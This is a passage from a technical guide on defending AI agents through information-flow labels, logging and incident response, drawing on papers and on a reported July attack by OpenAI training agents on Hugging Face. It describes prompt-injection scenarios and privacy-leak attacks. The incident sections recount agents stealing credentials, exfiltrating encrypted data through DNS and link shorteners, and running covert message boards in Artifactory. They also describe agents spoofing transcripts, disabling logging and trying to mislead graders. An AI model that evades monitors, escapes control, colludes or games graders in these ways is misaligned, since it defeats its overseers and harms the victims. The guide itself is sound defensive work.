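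A filter is less likely to stop every attempt by a persistent agent, but repeated attempts can give it more chances to raise an alarm. Hatagale counts 56 actions in the July attack that carried data out, about 0.3% of the total. Suppose a filter could read what those actions sent and had an independent 95% chance of blocking each one. It would have only about a 6% chance of blocking all 56, but it would raise about 53 alarms. Someone who noticed the first few could have cut the connection before most of the data left. In the actual attack, encoding would probably have prevented many of those alarms.

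Operators can leave several jobs to filters. A secret scanner can block code that contains a working key, and a pattern can mask card numbers before they reach a log. The people involved usually want these filters to succeed, and a false alarm takes them a minute to clear up. An injection classifier can block tool results if it raises almost no false alarms on the agent's own work. If it raises more, operators should only record its score and use it alongside other signals.

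Developers shouldn't rely on text filters to decide whether private data may leave the system or whether an agent may take an irreversible action. For example, a shop's agent has to put a customer's address in a delivery email, but a filter that looks for addresses will match whether the address belongs to the recipient or to someone else. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of whose address it is, such as a label that stays with the address as the agent works.

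## Tracking data inside an agent

Information-flow control tracks where an agent's data came from. The harness attaches a label to every piece of data and updates the label as the agent copies, combines or summarises the data. Before the data goes to a tool or a person, the harness checks the label. Ordinary code does the checking, so persuasive wording in an email can't change the result.

### Secrecy and trustworthiness

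Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the method to three works of the 1970s. In 1973 D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out a secrecy rule that sensitive data may not flow to anyone without clearance for it. Dorothy Denning generalized this in 1976 by giving each value a security class and using an ordering of the classes to determine which flows a system permits. In 1977 K. J. Biba applied similar thinking to integrity, or trustworthiness, with a rule that low-integrity data may not influence an action that requires high integrity.

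In an agent, each value x has a secrecy level C(x) and an integrity level I(x). A value made from a and b takes the more restrictive level of each kind:

C = max(C(a), C(b)) and I = min(I(a), I(b))

A summary of a secret report and an anonymous web page is therefore as secret as the report and as untrustworthy as the page. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if both of these conditions hold:

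C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s)

Here C(d) is the highest secrecy level of data that destination d may receive, and I(d) is the lowest integrity level it accepts. A public website has a low C(d), and a payment tool should have a high I(d).

### An inbox with a planted instruction

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's email and then send October's sales figure to the accountant. The owner types the accountant's address into the request. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to send the figure to a different address.

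The shop uses two secrecy levels, public and private, and two integrity levels, untrusted and trusted. Its email tool requires a trusted address and trusted text. The accountant may receive private data, but every other outside address may receive only public data. The owner's screen can show data at any level.

Any part of a conversation can influence what the model does next, so the simplest design gives the whole conversation a single label, which can only become more restrictive as the agent reads more data. The alternative is to label each value separately.

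| Step | Single label for the conversation | Separate label for the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request and the accountant's address | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| Read the inbox | Private, untrusted | Private, untrusted |
| Write the summary | Private, untrusted | Private, untrusted |
| Read October's figure from the accounts | Private, untrusted | Private, trusted |

The two designs then permit different calls.

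| Call | Single label | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Show the summary to the owner | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send the figure to the accountant | Refused, because the conversation is untrusted | Allowed |
| Send the figure to the planted address | Refused, because the conversation is private and untrusted | Refused, because the address is untrusted and may receive only public data |

With a single label, the agent can't send any email once it has read the inbox. It could send the figure first, but in many tasks it needs something from the inbox before it can act.

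Separate labels let the legitimate email through, but they are valid only if the model that chooses the calls hasn't read the inbox. Otherwise, an instruction planted there could get the model to send September's figure instead of October's, and the email would pass every check because both the figure and the address are trusted. Once the model has read untrusted text, its choices are untrusted too, so a single label again covers the whole agent.

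### Separate models for planning and reading

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way around this. A planning model receives the user's request and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It returns its results as named variables, which the planning model can pass on without reading their contents. In the shop, the planted instruction would reach only the second model, which could at worst write a false summary.

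In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planning model writes its plan as code from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about those records. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues published the same year, lets the model plan again after each tool result. It keeps one label for everything the planning model has seen and separate labels for the inputs of each call. To keep the planning model's label from becoming too restrictive, FIDES can hide a result in a variable and ask an isolated model questions about it.

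### Plans checked before they run

If an agent remembers earlier requests, malicious data it saves during one request can cause harm in a later one. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent follows the request and sends the money to the attacker.

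In SPA, a design for such agents, the planning model writes one complete plan per request before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving stored data, calling a tool, having an isolated model read text, displaying output, branching and looping. This makes plans simple enough for a checker to work out every label in advance and reject any plan in which a tool call would break the flow rule. SPA doesn't let the planning model revise a rejected plan, because repeated attempts could eventually get an unsafe one accepted.

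SPA stores each result with its label. When the model plans a later request, it receives only a description of the result, such as its format and purpose. Tuesday's plan can therefore retrieve the bank account without exposing the planning model to the invoice. The account is still labeled untrusted, so the checker rejects the payment.

### Disposable branches

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an ordinary agent with a single label read untrusted material without making that label more restrictive. Before opening a public bug report, for example, the agent creates a branch, which is a copy of the conversation with the same label. The branch reads the report and becomes untrusted. It can return only values in a format the agent fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity from a short list, with no free text. The harness then discards the branch, so the report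 never enters the main conversation. The operator must still decide whether to trust the returned values, because a hijacked branch can report a false severity.

APPA's labels express secrecy as a set of permitted readers. A brief that combines a personnel file with a finance file may go only to people who are permitted to read both. Before running a tool call, APPA also calculates the label the call would produce. A check of only the agent's current label would allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in one call, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential when the call begins.

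When APPA refuses a call, it gives the agent a list of permitted options, which can include completing a required earlier step, cleaning the data, using a branch, or getting approval for that exact call.

### Rules inside the database

Many agents get their data by querying a database, and one answer can combine thousands of records. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes Data Flow Control, in which the database itself enforces the flow rules. An administrator writes policies about which records may contribute to a result. One policy removes any line of a public report that uses data from fewer than three people. Ordinary access control can't do this because it governs who may read the records, not how a query combines them.

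Another policy addresses prompt injection. Each record carries a mark showing whether its text has passed a check, and the database drops any result that draws on an unchecked record. If a merchant hides an instruction in an unchecked product description, an agent summarising the products never receives it. But the mark is only as reliable as the check. Summers and colleagues suggest human review or pattern matching, and pattern matching has the weaknesses of any string filter.

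Recording every row that contributes to a query's answer can slow the query more than 10,000-fold, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). *Data Flow Control* (2026) avoids this by rewriting each query so that the database checks the data-flow policy while computing the answer. In tests on five database systems, the checks added almost no time to TPC-H, a standard set of queries. The tests didn't measure how many tasks agents completed or how many attacks succeeded.

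### Completed tasks and successful attacks

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with two models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and again after splitting each task into several requests. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA and FIDES with three models on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 agent security tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks. The table combines each test's results across models and compares each design with a similar agent without flow checks.

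| Design | Test | Tasks completed, unchecked | Tasks completed, checked | Attacks that succeeded, unchecked | Attacks that succeeded, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo banking | 69% | 38% | 0.8% | 0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53% | 29% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, split requests | 63% | 35% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| FIDES | AgentThreatBench | 90% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| FIDES | Bench-Corp | 91% | 41% | 33% | 31% |
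| APPA | AgentThreatBench | 90% | 71% | 33% | 0% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp | 91% | 89% | 33% | 0% |

The AgentDojo attacks rarely worked even without flow checks, partly because planning before reading already stops most of them. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack require an action that the task's plan would never contain. Newer models also resist these attacks without any defence. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 runs, so Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests. The zeros for CaMeL and SPA are therefore weak evidence that labels stop attacks. There is much clearer evidence that the checks make agents less useful, since both designs completed over 40% fewer tasks with them on. SPA's 0.2% represents two runs in which the checker had rejected the plan, so these may be scoring errors.

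Attacks that succeeded about a third of the time against unguarded agents never succeeded in 1,320 episodes guarded by APPA. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, but the rule assumes independent episodes, and these were 30 repetitions of each of 44 tasks. If every repetition of a task had the same outcome, there would be only 44 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 6.6%. Neither limit applies to attackers who adapt to APPA.

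The results are a poor guide to how well FIDES can work. Kravchenko and colleagues chose its policies, which left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a message only once. They also designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features, which helps explain why APPA lost so few tasks there. When they removed branches from APPA, the share of tasks completed with one model fell from 88% to 56.5%. When they removed the suggested ways forward instead, it fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so these features account for much of APPA's usefulness but not for the lack of successful attacks.

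Kravchenko and colleagues don't report what APPA costs in time or computing, but designs that use extra models or branches need additional model calls.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Even good test results can't rule out a mistake in the tracking code. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL. For example, inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result count as trusted. They created the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such mistakes by proof. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the conversation's label.

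Their main theorem compares two runs of a program that differ only in their untrusted inputs, such as two versions of an email. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theorem is about probabilities. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the possible trusted outputs in the two cases. If the program always finishes, then μ = ν, and the attacker's choice of email has no effect on the trusted outputs. If some runs don't finish, the two can differ slightly:

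Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences over all outputs, and div is the probability that a run doesn't finish. If 10% of runs don't finish, whichever of the two emails is used, switching emails can't change the probability of any trusted output by more than 10 percentage points. The theorem also covers secrecy, limiting how much secret inputs can affect public outputs.

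Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorems apply to the interpreter that actually runs the agent, and they hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

These guarantees depend on the developer labeling every data source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. They also assume that the model's answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities and that all tools and data sources are part of the program. A real mail server is outside the program, so the proof doesn't cover what it does with a message. The integrity guarantee also doesn't hold where a program deliberately marks untrusted data as trusted, though a second theorem shows that doing so still can't leak secrets.

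### When the model decides whether a rule applies

Some privacy defences state a rule in the prompt and rely on the model to notice when it applies. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well this works. In its scenarios, an assistant holds one person's private records and an outsider tries to get them. The prompt instructed the assistant to check the identity of anyone who requested information and to get the owner's consent before sharing it.

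This defence leaked at most 3% of the sensitive items under the attacks its designers had prepared for. Shim and colleagues then tried three approaches that didn't look like requests for information. Inviting the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document leaked 52.2%. Splitting the instruction and the disclosure between an email and a shared page leaked 43.8%. Asking the assistant to clean up a list of true and false records leaked the most, at 75.6%. The assistant deleted the false records, which showed the outsider that the rest were true.

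The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every outgoing call in code, regardless of how the model interprets the task. Private records carry their owner's label, and FlowSeal tracks which ones the agent has read. If the agent then writes to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the text with those records and approves or blocks it. With FlowSeal, the same three approaches leaked between 0.5% and 2.3%. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the prompt. A run cost 10.9 cents, up from 9.2 cents with no defence, and took 37% longer.

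An attacker can't prevent FlowSeal's check from happening, but the check still relies on a model's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with automatic approval, leaks in the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. With automatic refusal, the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal also withheld too much when the owner was willing to consent. It shared 32.7% of the items it should have shared, while the prompt-based defences shared between 61% and 86%.

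### Labels that spread until nothing is allowed

Combining data can only make labels more restrictive, so in a long task almost everything can end up labeled private and untrusted. SPA's checker stopped about 53% of the single-request runs, usually because a plan would have passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted data. TypeGuard, another flow-control design, had the same problem. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

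The TypeGuard paper responds that no secure policy would allow what many of these tasks require. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but companies need agents that can act on messages from outsiders.

More precise labels can make some of this work possible again. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling each field of a document and setting a requirement for each input of a tool. The shop's email tool, for example, could require a trusted address but accept untrusted text, so that the agent could forward a customer's question to the accountant. Siddiqui and colleagues propose passing on labels only from inputs that appear to have influenced the model's output. This would block fewer calls, but a wrong estimate of influence could remove a label that should have stayed.

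### Deliberate release

Other tasks need an explicit exception. Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to send the figure for whichever month the accountant's email mentions. The month comes from an email, so the month and the figure the agent looks up with it are both untrusted. The harness could check that the value is one of the twelve months and then mark it as trusted. Someone who forged the email could choose the wrong month but couldn't add an address or any other text. A choice among twelve months carries at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information.

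Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that allows such exceptions, in the LLMbda calculus. The planning model writes the exceptions into its plan before the agent reads any real data. With the flow checks on, Randori completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, which is close to CaMeL's result without checks. Removing the exceptions lowered the share from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. The tests used only 16 different tasks, so each figure has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

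The exceptions also let through two attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planning model had marked whatever the file contained as trusted. Without the exception, the harness would block both the attack and a genuine payment. In many of the 1,296 runs, the plan alone was enough to stop the attack. Only 423 runs depended on the labels, and the two successful attacks are about 0.5% of those.

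APPA allows an exception for one exact call at a time, so approval to send a document to one person doesn't cover the next email. A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve the exception, within limits the operator sets in advance. The log shows every exception, but whoever approves a call can still misjudge it.

### Information revealed by choices

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it, as the assistant did by deleting only the false records. Programs can do the same. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays the same and is never labelled secret. The program can then send an email if the variable is still "rich", which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL misses a leak of this kind.

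SPA prevents secrets from leaking through a program's decisions by applying a condition's label to every step that depends on the condition, whichever branch the program takes. The LLMbda calculus stops a run if a decision based on a secret would change a less secret conversation. Both methods also stop some harmless runs. FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through such decisions, according to Garby and colleagues.

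Retries can also leak secrets. CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside its tracking system, and whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt reveals only one bit, but an attacker who could trigger retries freely could find a bank balance of up to a million pounds, to the nearest pound, in about 20 attempts by halving the range each time.

Randori avoids this by retrying in a practice round with invented data. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends Data Flow Control from database queries to an agent's other actions. Unlike SPA, when it blocks an action, it shows the model which rule the action broke so that the model can try again. That may save tasks that SPA would abandon, but the operator should limit the number of retries and check that the explanations don't reveal secrets.

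### Wrong labels at the source

All these designs need correct initial labels. A company might label its whole customer database as trusted because it owns the database, even though outsiders can write to parts of it. The attack on Salesforce's Agentforce began with instructions in a sales enquiry form. Those instructions would have passed the integrity check in a harness that treated everything in the customer database as trusted. The developer therefore has to label each field by who can write to it.

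A missing check can be as harmful as a wrong label. One of the FIDES setups that Kravchenko and colleagues tested did not check data passing from the agent's memory to the user. When the instructions encouraged the agent to follow text it read, poisoned memories led to successful attacks in 103 of 150 runs.

APPA labels data from an unclassified tool as unknown, and the agent can work with that data until a check needs the missing label. An approved procedure must then supply the label, or the call fails. An operator can therefore classify the most dangerous tools first instead of classifying hundreds at once. However, if the procedure uses a classifier, the classifier's errors can lead to wrong labels.

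### Harm that breaks no flow rule

Data with a correct label can still be wrong. A trusted supplier can send a mistaken bill, and the flow rule will let the agent pay it. An attacker can also keep an agent busy without stealing or changing anything. None of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed describes a protection against attacks that make an agent unavailable.

Flow control also does little against overreach. SPA treats the plan as trustworthy because it comes from the user's request, and isn't designed to prevent harm caused by the model's own poor alignment. If the planning model decides to delete a folder to make room for a file, every value in the call may be trusted. APPA and the LLMbda calculus don't treat the model as trustworthy, but they would also allow the deletion unless someone had written a rule against it. Fixed limits on tools and credentials are a better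 defence here.

Data would have been especially hard to track inside the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Many could run programs of their own, and a program can mix any data it can read. To be safe, the harness would have had to give a program's output the most restrictive label on any data the program could read. The agents also left messages for one another in Artifactory's folder names, which carry no labels. Once data leaves the harness this way, the operator has to follow it by other means, such as network logs.

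## Watching data flows across networks and services

Even when a harness can't follow data through an agent's own programs, the data must enter and leave through files, network connections and accounts. The operator can record activity on all three from outside the agent.

### Linking records to one run

| Record | Where to collect it | What to record besides the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The harness | The tool, its inputs and the size of the result |
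| Process starts | A sensor on the node | The program, the program that started it and the container |
| File reads | The node sensor or the storage service | The file and the number of bytes |
| Network connections | The network gateway | Source, destination and bytes in each direction |
| Credential use | The service that accepts the credential | Which credential, from what address, for what operation |
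| Changes to shared storage | The storage service | The object's name and size, who wrote it and who can read it |

To combine these records, the operator needs to know which agent run each one belongs to. The scheduling software can give each run a unique identifier when the run starts. Admission control can attach the identifier to the run's pod, and the service that issues credentials can include it in the run's tokens. The node sensor records a container and the gateway records a network address, so the operator also needs a list of which container and address each run had, and when. The operator can then search for one identifier to find all the records from that run.

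This link breaks when agents share credentials or services. OpenAI's agents shared a credential for Artifactory, a package service, so the credential couldn't be used to tell which agent had written a file. A gateway would also have recorded Artifactory as the source of any web request Artifactory made for the agents. To trace such a request to a run, an operator has to match the gateway's records with Artifactory's log.

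The operator should collect the records where the agent can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained spoofed sections, in which agents made it look as though they were running one command while they ran another. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Whichever account is right, a node sensor provides an independent check. If the transcript shows a test command and the sensor records an upload program running, the mismatch should raise an alarm.

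Intruders can also target the sensors. During the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Records should therefore go straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones.

### Five signals that don't depend on content

The simplest signal is a destination that no earlier run in the same role has contacted. Another is unusual volume, such as a run sending ten times as much data in an hour as runs in that role normally do.

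Regular polling suggests a program is waiting for instructions. To detect it, the operator measures the time between a run's successive contacts with one destination, then divides the standard deviation of these intervals by their mean. A ratio near zero means the contacts are almost evenly spaced. A rule might flag a run that has at least 100 contacts with a destination and a ratio below 0.1.

A credential used somewhere other than where it was issued suggests theft. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has ready-made rules that detect when a cloud token is used from several IP addresses or a long-term key is used from a new one. The fifth signal is an agent reading private data and then writing to a public location, which can reveal a leak even if the agent encrypted the data in between.

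Elastic advises against exempting approved agents from rules like these. For example, an operator can ignore routine package installations on a machine that builds software, but should still raise an alarm when that machine collects credentials or contacts an unusual destination.

### One rule and one run

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to download suppliers' catalogues from a public file-sharing site and convert them. A run of this agent normally sends out at most 200 KB an hour. The shop's rule adds up each run's points over any one-hour period, counting each signal once, and raises an alarm at three points.

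- New destination: 1 point
- More than 2 MB sent out: 1 point
- Regular polling: 1 point
- Private read followed by a public write: 2 points
- Credential used from outside the company's network: 3 points

One catalogue contains an attack that takes over the agent's machine. The gateway can't read encrypted traffic to the file-sharing site, so the shop treats every upload there as public.

| Time | Event in run 417 | Volume | Points so far |
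|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Starts and receives its own credential | None | 0 |
| 14:02 | Downloads a catalogue from the file-sharing site | 3 MB in | 0 |
| 14:06 | Begins contacting the site every 5 seconds | 1 KB each time | 0 |
| 14:14 | Makes the 100th contact | 100 KB in | 1 |
| 14:20 | Reads an archive of customers' orders | 16 MB read | 1 |
| 14:23 | Sends a first file to the site | 3.2 MB out | 4 |
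| 14:24 to 14:27 | Sends four more files | 12.8 MB out | 4 |
| 14:31 | Its credential is used from an outside address | None | 7 |

The alarm goes off at 14:23, when 80% of the archive is still inside the company. The site adds no points because the role involves using it every day.

Without a common identifier, the shop couldn't connect the read in the storage log with the uploads in the gateway log. The gateway's records would give only two points, for polling and volume. The stolen credential would trigger the first alarm at 14:31, four minutes after the last file had left.

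Harmless automation can also score three points. A program that publishes the shop's prices every night might read a private database, upload a public list and poll for confirmation. The shop should exempt only that file and destination, up to the usual size, rather than the whole program. It should also test the rule on a month of old records before letting it alert staff. If 0.1% of 5,000 daily runs reached three points for harmless reasons, staff would get five false alarms a day.

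### The dataset that carried commands

The script that checked a public dataset for commands every five seconds would have made 17,280 requests a day from each compromised Hugging Face worker, at almost perfectly even intervals. It also uploaded a file describing the worker and its network when it started, along with the machine's temporary credentials.

The agents' uploads were frequent too. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examines two public Hugging Face repositories that agents used to store tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects uploaded over 8 hours and 36 minutes, slightly more than one a minute. It found four systems for sending commands to compromised machines. The agents encrypted stolen secrets but only compressed most of the status messages.

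*Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an encrypted channel that checked for commands every seven seconds. According to the post, one of the agents' scripts removed a token from its output, probably to keep security systems from finding and disabling the token. Removing it would defeat a scanner that looks for secrets but wouldn't change the timing of the channel's requests.

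Hugging Face ran both the workers and the site that hosted the datasets, so it could have looked for its own production machines repeatedly writing to a stranger's public dataset. A worker might need to save a converted copy of the dataset it is processing, but it shouldn't need to keep sending files to an unrelated one.

Early on 12 July, agents took a private 16 MB archive from the CyberGym benchmark, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Encryption hides a file's contents but barely changes its size, so the public uploads would have totalled about the same size as the private download. Linking the download to the uploads would have been harder than in the shop's log, because Hugging Face had no run identifiers for OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face would have had to rely on credentials and source addresses, and the agents had several of both.

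### Machine credentials and 181 new devices

A cloud credential issued to a server should normally be used only from that server. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), agents used temporary cloud credentials from outside addresses at 17:33 on 11 July, less than an hour and a half after they first ran a command on a worker. More than two hours later, they started the privileged pod that gave them control of a node. An alarm at 17:33 could have given Hugging Face time to stop them from starting the pod.

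HiddenLayer found another machine credential in the public repositories. The cloud service had issued it at 18:01, the agents published it two to three hours later, and it remained valid until 00:13, so anyone who found it could have had at least three hours to use it. However, monitoring for credentials used from a different machine does not catch an intruder who uses a stolen credential from the machine it belongs to, as agents also did at Hugging Face.

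The agents' stolen key to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale's software, was reusable. Tailscale (2026) reports that the agents copied it to outside sandboxes and used it over several days to enrol 181 devices. noze instead describes these as devices the agents reached. Tailscale's account is more likely to be right, because the key was for enrolling devices and Tailscale designed the process.

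The key belonged to Hugging Face's automated testing system. Such systems often create and discard many machines a day, so a count of new devices might not have revealed the agents. The devices' location was a better clue, because they connected from outside that system. Tailscale suggests checking a device's address range before admitting it with a testing role.

The agents turned off the Tailscale program's logging on the devices they enrolled. But if a company has enabled network flow logs, which record which devices connected and how much data they exchanged, the machine at the other end still reports the connection. The company can then set an alarm for any connection that only one end reports. Tailscale acknowledges that customers have to enable these logs and write the alarm rule themselves, which is a lot of work.

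Flow logs can also show what an intruder didn't take. The agents read an internal Hugging Face database, but according to noze, the flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from it.

### Messages between runs that should be separate

Data can leak between an operator's agents without leaving the operator's network. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of its training environments, but agents found ways to exchange messages through shared infrastructure.

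The message board in Artifactory carried data from one run to another. Within a few hours of the main board's first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, according to Wijk and colleagues. From then until the end of 13 July, agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. When OpenAI shut the board down, it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories.

An operator could detect such a board without understanding the messages. The operator checks which other runs read or list each object that a run creates in shared storage. If the runs are supposed to be separate, no other run should do either. The check needs to exempt packages that the service has fetched from outside, because many runs legitimately download the same ones.

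Agents could use that exception to send each other messages. They noticed one another because Artifactory's cache showed which paths other users had fetched. If a service records every requested address where other users can see it, an agent can leave a message in an address it requests, even without permission to write files. OpenAI observed such messages during training. The operator should flag requests for packages that don't exist and preferably hide each run's requests from other runs.

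OpenAI did detect the board's users after its monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board.

### Joining weak signals with a language model

A fixed rule works only for combinations that someone thought of in advance. Hugging Face also uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in its security alerts. The company says that correlating several alerts exposed the July intrusion, but its disclosure doesn't list those alerts or give the system's error rate.

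This kind of triage can help because alerts that are ambiguous on their own may have only one plausible explanation together. A dataset worker might start a command line for maintenance, request a token because of a configuration error, or contact a new site for an update. If one worker does all three within ten minutes, an intrusion is much more likely. A model that receives the three alerts together, with a description of the worker's job, can raise a single alarm even if nobody has written a rule for that combination.

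The model can also assess behaviour that is too vague to define in a rule. HiddenLayer found that agents ran the same exploit against six copies of a pod within six minutes and got identical results. Elastic lists repeated successes, expert commands followed by malformed ones, and searches for benchmark names as signs of an AI agent. It recommends using these signs as context for other alarms, not as grounds for automatic blocking.

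Accounts differ on how well Hugging Face's triage worked. noze writes that the alerts were not correlated during the attack. Miggo's *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face* says that the system did correlate them but gave the result too low a priority to page anyone. Hugging Face's disclosure supports Miggo on the correlation, and noze agrees that the priority was too low. The triage therefore recognised the attack but did not stop it early.

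Other evidence is weaker. Elastic replayed the intrusion through its own triage product, but it used mock data based on the published reports, so the test doesn't show how well the product would work with the noisy data of a real company. Elastic also advertises that its own team's triage time fell from 30 minutes to under 3, but this doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That monitoring also covers tool actions, so it is broader than alert triage. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate. The victim of an attack can't use this method because it doesn't have the attacking agents' reasoning.

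Wijk and colleagues, who used AI agents to search their transcripts, call those agents "often-unreliable". A triage model should therefore link every conclusion to the original records so that a person can check it. Any tools the model has should be read-only, because an attacker can write instructions into file names, commands and other text that ends up in the logs. OpenAI's agents had already tried to influence automated graders by printing misleading output.

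### What monitoring can miss

When traffic is encrypted, a gateway can usually see which site a workload contacts, when, and how much it sends, but not which dataset or account it uses there. A company can get those details from the service's logs if it runs the service or the provider shares them. Decrypting traffic at the gateway would also reveal the account, but not the contents of files that the agent encrypted before sending.

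A permitted service can also carry data in ways its owner never intended. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how agents that could only fetch web pages used a link-shortening service to store programs. The agents created almost a million short links, each holding a fragment and the address of the next link. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from these links. They also report that agents sent data out through DNS requests, which computers normally use to look up a site's network address. An operator should count requests and distinct addresses as well as uploaded bytes, because even a request to read a page can carry data.

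Slow leaks can stay below any threshold. If run 417 had waited more than an hour after reading the archive and then sent 1 MB an hour, it would have leaked the whole archive in 16 hours without triggering the volume signal or the read-then-write signal. Monitoring over longer periods helps, but it also connects more unrelated events. A single stolen key is too small for a volume rule to detect over any period. For such cases, OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires. A typical one is a fake credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

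Logs also have gaps, often because the activity took place on someone else's systems. Intelliway dates the agents' first transfer of data to a public request-capture service to 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no sensors on the Modal container the agents were using at the time. In September, it still didn't know about the list of short links that the Swarm traces investigators had found, although it recognised the links' contents as material it already had.

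Finally, detailed monitoring itself accumulates private data. The inputs of tool calls can include customers' letters and employees' questions about their health or pay, and a shared identifier makes it easy to assemble everything one person asked an agent to do. Intruders may also read the logs. At Hugging Face, according to noze, the agents reached operational data in the dataset server's logs of search queries. For most of the signals described here, the operator needs only times, sizes, addresses and identifiers. The operator can keep those for months, delete the full text of tool calls after a few days unless an investigation needs it, and require a second person's approval before anyone connects a run to a named employee.

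## Responding to an incident within minutes

Monitoring limits the damage only if somebody acts on the alarm in time. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, but responders began stopping the agents' runs only at 17:37. In between, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read 956 stored secrets, gained root access on a node and created an administrator account for themselves in Artifactory.

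The alarm was about unusual requests by accounts connected with Artifactory, and staff traced them to ExploitGym runs only later. Some investigation is unavoidable, but a company can decide in advance whom to page, what that person may switch off, and in what order.

### The order of the steps

| Step | Reason to do it early | Risk of doing it too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Page a person | The later decisions need someone to make them | Too many pages teach staff to ignore them |
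| 2. Cut outbound access | Data stops leaving and commands stop arriving | The intruder learns that someone has noticed |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Copies outside the company stop working | Legitimate services that share them fail |
| 4. Stop the runs | The agents can't do anything more | Memory and temporary files disappear |
| 5. Preserve evidence | Short-lived machines may soon vanish | Copying takes time while the intruder is active |
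| 6. Find what the agents touched | Responders learn which keys and data are at risk | A hasty search misses some of them |
| 7. Rebuild | Hidden programs disappear | Evidence disappears too, and the original flaw may return |
| 8. Notify | Others can protect themselves | The first account may be wrong |

Responders cut outbound access early because a gateway can do it in seconds, it leaves the machine's memory and files intact, and they can reverse it if the alarm proves false. They should close every route at once, including those through internal services. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, describes agents switching to another route whenever they lost one.

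Cutting network access doesn't disable credentials that the intruder has already copied elsewhere, so responders have to revoke them within minutes. They should begin with signing keys and administrator credentials, because anyone who holds those can create new credentials. They should also stop the compromised workload from requesting new tokens. At Hugging Face, the agents' pods replaced themselves when deleted, so deleting them would have achieved little while the credential used to create them still worked.

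A company whose own agents are misbehaving can also pause them all, which may be quicker than tracking down every credential. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, but OpenAI could have ended the attack by pausing them. The attack weakened considerably when many of the agents stopped on 12 July. If an agent is deleting data or making payments, responders should stop it before doing anything else, even if they lose some evidence.

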